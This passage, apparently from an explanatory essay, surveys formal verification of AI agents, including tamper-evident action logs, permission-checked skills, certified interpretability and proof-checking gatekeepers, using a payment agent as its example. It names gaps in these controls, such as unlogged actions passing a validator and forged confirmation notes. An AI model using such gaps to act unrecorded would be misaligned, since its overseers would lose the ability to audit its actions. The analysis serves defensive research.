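In words, the recorder seals the entry before the action takes effect. They write ε_tc for the probability that this fails. The chance that an attacker gets a bad run past the validator is then at most

(chance of breaking the cryptography) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The term ε_dep covers inputs that nobody declared or captured, and ε_clock covers faults in the recorder's clock. An unlogged file access like those in the Copilot case would probably fall under ε_dep. Stronger cryptography doesn't reduce these three terms, and Rhodes and Kang don't estimate their size.

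They do show how to justify the assumption that logging is complete. If only the effector has the credentials to make payments, and it must wait for the recorder's signed acknowledgement before each one, every payment has an entry. The payment company would have to find every password and service account that can move money. A forgotten account in an old accounting program could make a payment that leaves no entry, and the validator would still accept the log.

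In a prototype on one machine, the system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. The validator rejected every altered record and every recorded action that lacked permission, in 10,000 trials of each kind of attack. Rhodes and Kang did not test actions that never reached the log. They wrote their proofs on paper, without a proof assistant, and they note that a run can satisfy every rule and still be harmful if the rules were badly chosen.

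*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the same division to skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The method analyses the scripts for every effect they could have, and the harness rejects any tool call outside a declared list of permissions. It treats the language model as an adversary that may request anything. This works because the list is short. With ten permissions, plus "not permitted" as an eleventh case, a computer can check all 11⁸ (about 214 million) possible sequences of eight calls. But an agent with permission to send payments could still pay the wrong account.

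### Writing down what the network should do

To prove that a network uses its context properly, somebody first has to define proper use. This is possible for some small control tasks. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, prove that a simulated car steered by a small network stays on a road six metres wide, as long as the crosswind changes slowly and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. They divide the proof into three parts:

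1. If the controller satisfies a certain condition, the car stays on the road.
2. If the network satisfies a matching condition on its own scaled inputs, the controller satisfies its condition.
3. This particular network satisfies the condition on its inputs.

The controller's condition takes one line. Whenever the current and previous sensor readings are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, it requires

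|output + 2 × current reading − previous reading| < 1.25.

The network receives positions scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting meaningful quantities to the numbers inside a network. Their tool translates the condition automatically for this example.

For the payment agent, the condition might be "hold the payment unless the context contains a genuine confirmation". The network's inputs are tokens, and whether a confirmation is genuine isn't a property of tokens, since a forged note could contain exactly the same words as a true one. The company could instead require the model to hold the payment unless the context contains a certain signed entry, but an ordinary program can enforce that rule without the network.

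Network size is another obstacle. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest networks that anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. Specialised solvers can handle some properties of networks with up to millions of neurons.

### How hard the general problem is

Even when somebody has written the condition down, checking it can take too long. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Checking properties of these networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any input makes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, give a certain result. No algorithm can always answer this question for the idealised transformers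 that theorists study. An algorithm does exist when numbers have a fixed size, as on real computers, but in some cases the problem belongs to a harder class than NP-hardness alone implies.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines such results into a trilemma. No general procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound (it never certifies a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one) and fast at the same time.

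The paper's example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A system counts as good if its threshold is at most 0.05, so a system with a threshold of 0.04 is good and one with a threshold of 0.06 is bad. Their outputs differ only when x is between the two thresholds. A verifier that tests only x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same outputs from both systems, so it must either certify the bad one or reject the good one.

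This part of the argument applies to a verifier that only observes outputs, such as an outside auditor of a closed model. A verifier that could read the threshold would compare it with 0.05. A provider that has the weights still faces the NP-hardness result, which Agarwal also identifies as the relevant one for deployed language models because their context and numerical precision are finite.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but a company needs a proof about only one network. The company can also give up completeness by accepting a method that fails to certify some good models. The trilemma therefore doesn't rule out a useful proof about a particular model, but it is a reason not to expect a fast method that works for all models.

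### What a proof costs for a toy transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this difficulty on very small models. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs are possible, so they could prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them.

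They then looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. The models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. The more a proof relied on this explanation, the less computation it needed, but the less accuracy it could guarantee:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
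| Analyse the three paths through the model separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Use the full explanation of the model | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The models were equally accurate in all three rows, but the share of that accuracy that could be proved shrank. Each simplification leaves out small, irregular parts of the weights. The resulting errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst combination unless it shows why that combination doesn't occur. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

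The payment agent's model can't be run on every input, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 4,000-token context has 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. A proof would need a compact explanation of the model, and the errors can grow more in a network with many layers.

### Progress since 2024

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for certifying that an attention head in GPT-2, an old language model, still attends most to the same token when the numbers representing the input change slightly. In one test of two heads that other researchers had given the same role, one kept its target on all 60 sentences, but the method could certify the other on only one.

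However, the main changes they allowed were 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No other text lies within that range, so a certificate can't cover even a change from "3 March" to "4 March". On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, each sample took about 45 minutes and the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Some certificates for deeper layers also rely on an error estimate from samples, with a safety margin.

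A proof about one prompt is much easier to get. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt has a certain property. It explores the tree of possible answers and tracks the part it hasn't examined. Suppose complete answers that hold the payment have a combined probability of 90%, those that approve it have 4%, and the remaining 6% is unexamined. The probability of a hold is then between 90% and 96%. On five language models, BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based method did.

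The payment company could use this to show that the model almost always holds the payment in one logged context. The next invoice would need a new computation. The result also wouldn't show whether holding the payment was right, because the company has to define what counts as a correct answer.

Researchers are starting to represent neural networks themselves in proof assistants. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, define networks in Lean so that the same definition can be run and reasoned about. They want to close the gap between the network researchers analyse and the one a company runs, because the two may differ in rounding, data layout or GPU routines. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), AI agents wrote the proofs, Lean checked them, and a human expert checked that the formal statements meant what the researchers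 intended. The results cover idealised one-layer transformers with true-or-false inputs.

AI should reduce the work of proving memory code correct, because the rules are clear and the task is mostly labour. It might also find short proofs about neural networks that people have missed. But someone still has to decide what the payment agent should do with a doubtful note, and Lean checks only that a proof is correct, not that the statement is the right one to prove.

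### Proving the gatekeeper instead

Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argue that powerful AI will find every flaw in systems that have not been proved safe. For large models, Omohundro would leave the network itself unverified and put a gatekeeper between it and the world. The network would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, showing that the action meets a written specification. Checking a proof is quick and simple, so the gatekeeper could be a small program that developers can verify.

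Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used Python testing library, makes the opposing case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verification tools, and that a proof that treats computer arithmetic as exact ignores errors that occur in practice. Omohundro agrees that proofs about the weights of large models are impractical, but the two disagree about the specification. Hatfield-Dodds argues that if the specification describes the physical world, someone has to show that the description is accurate, so the problem only moves from the system to the specification.

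The two sides' main example is a machine that makes DNA. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that the machine would only check whether a sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board. Being on the list is much easier to prove, but safety then depends on the board's judgement, much as PerMIT's safety depends on the person at the gate.

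Other critics point out that no engineered system currently has a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. Engineers used formal tools to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but did not prove anything about the landing itself. Hatfield-Dodds still wants to use formal methods as one of several approaches, and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about them.

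For the payment agent, the case for the gatekeeper is stronger than the objections when the company can write its rule in terms of records that its own software creates. For example, the developers could prove that the harness enforces "No payment above €25,000 to a changed account without a ledger entry for that account" whatever the model does. The objections apply when the rule depends on facts outside those records, such as whether the person who answered the phone worked for the supplier. If a clerk only asks the agent whether the supplier seems trustworthy, there is no payment to block and no written rule to check the answer against.
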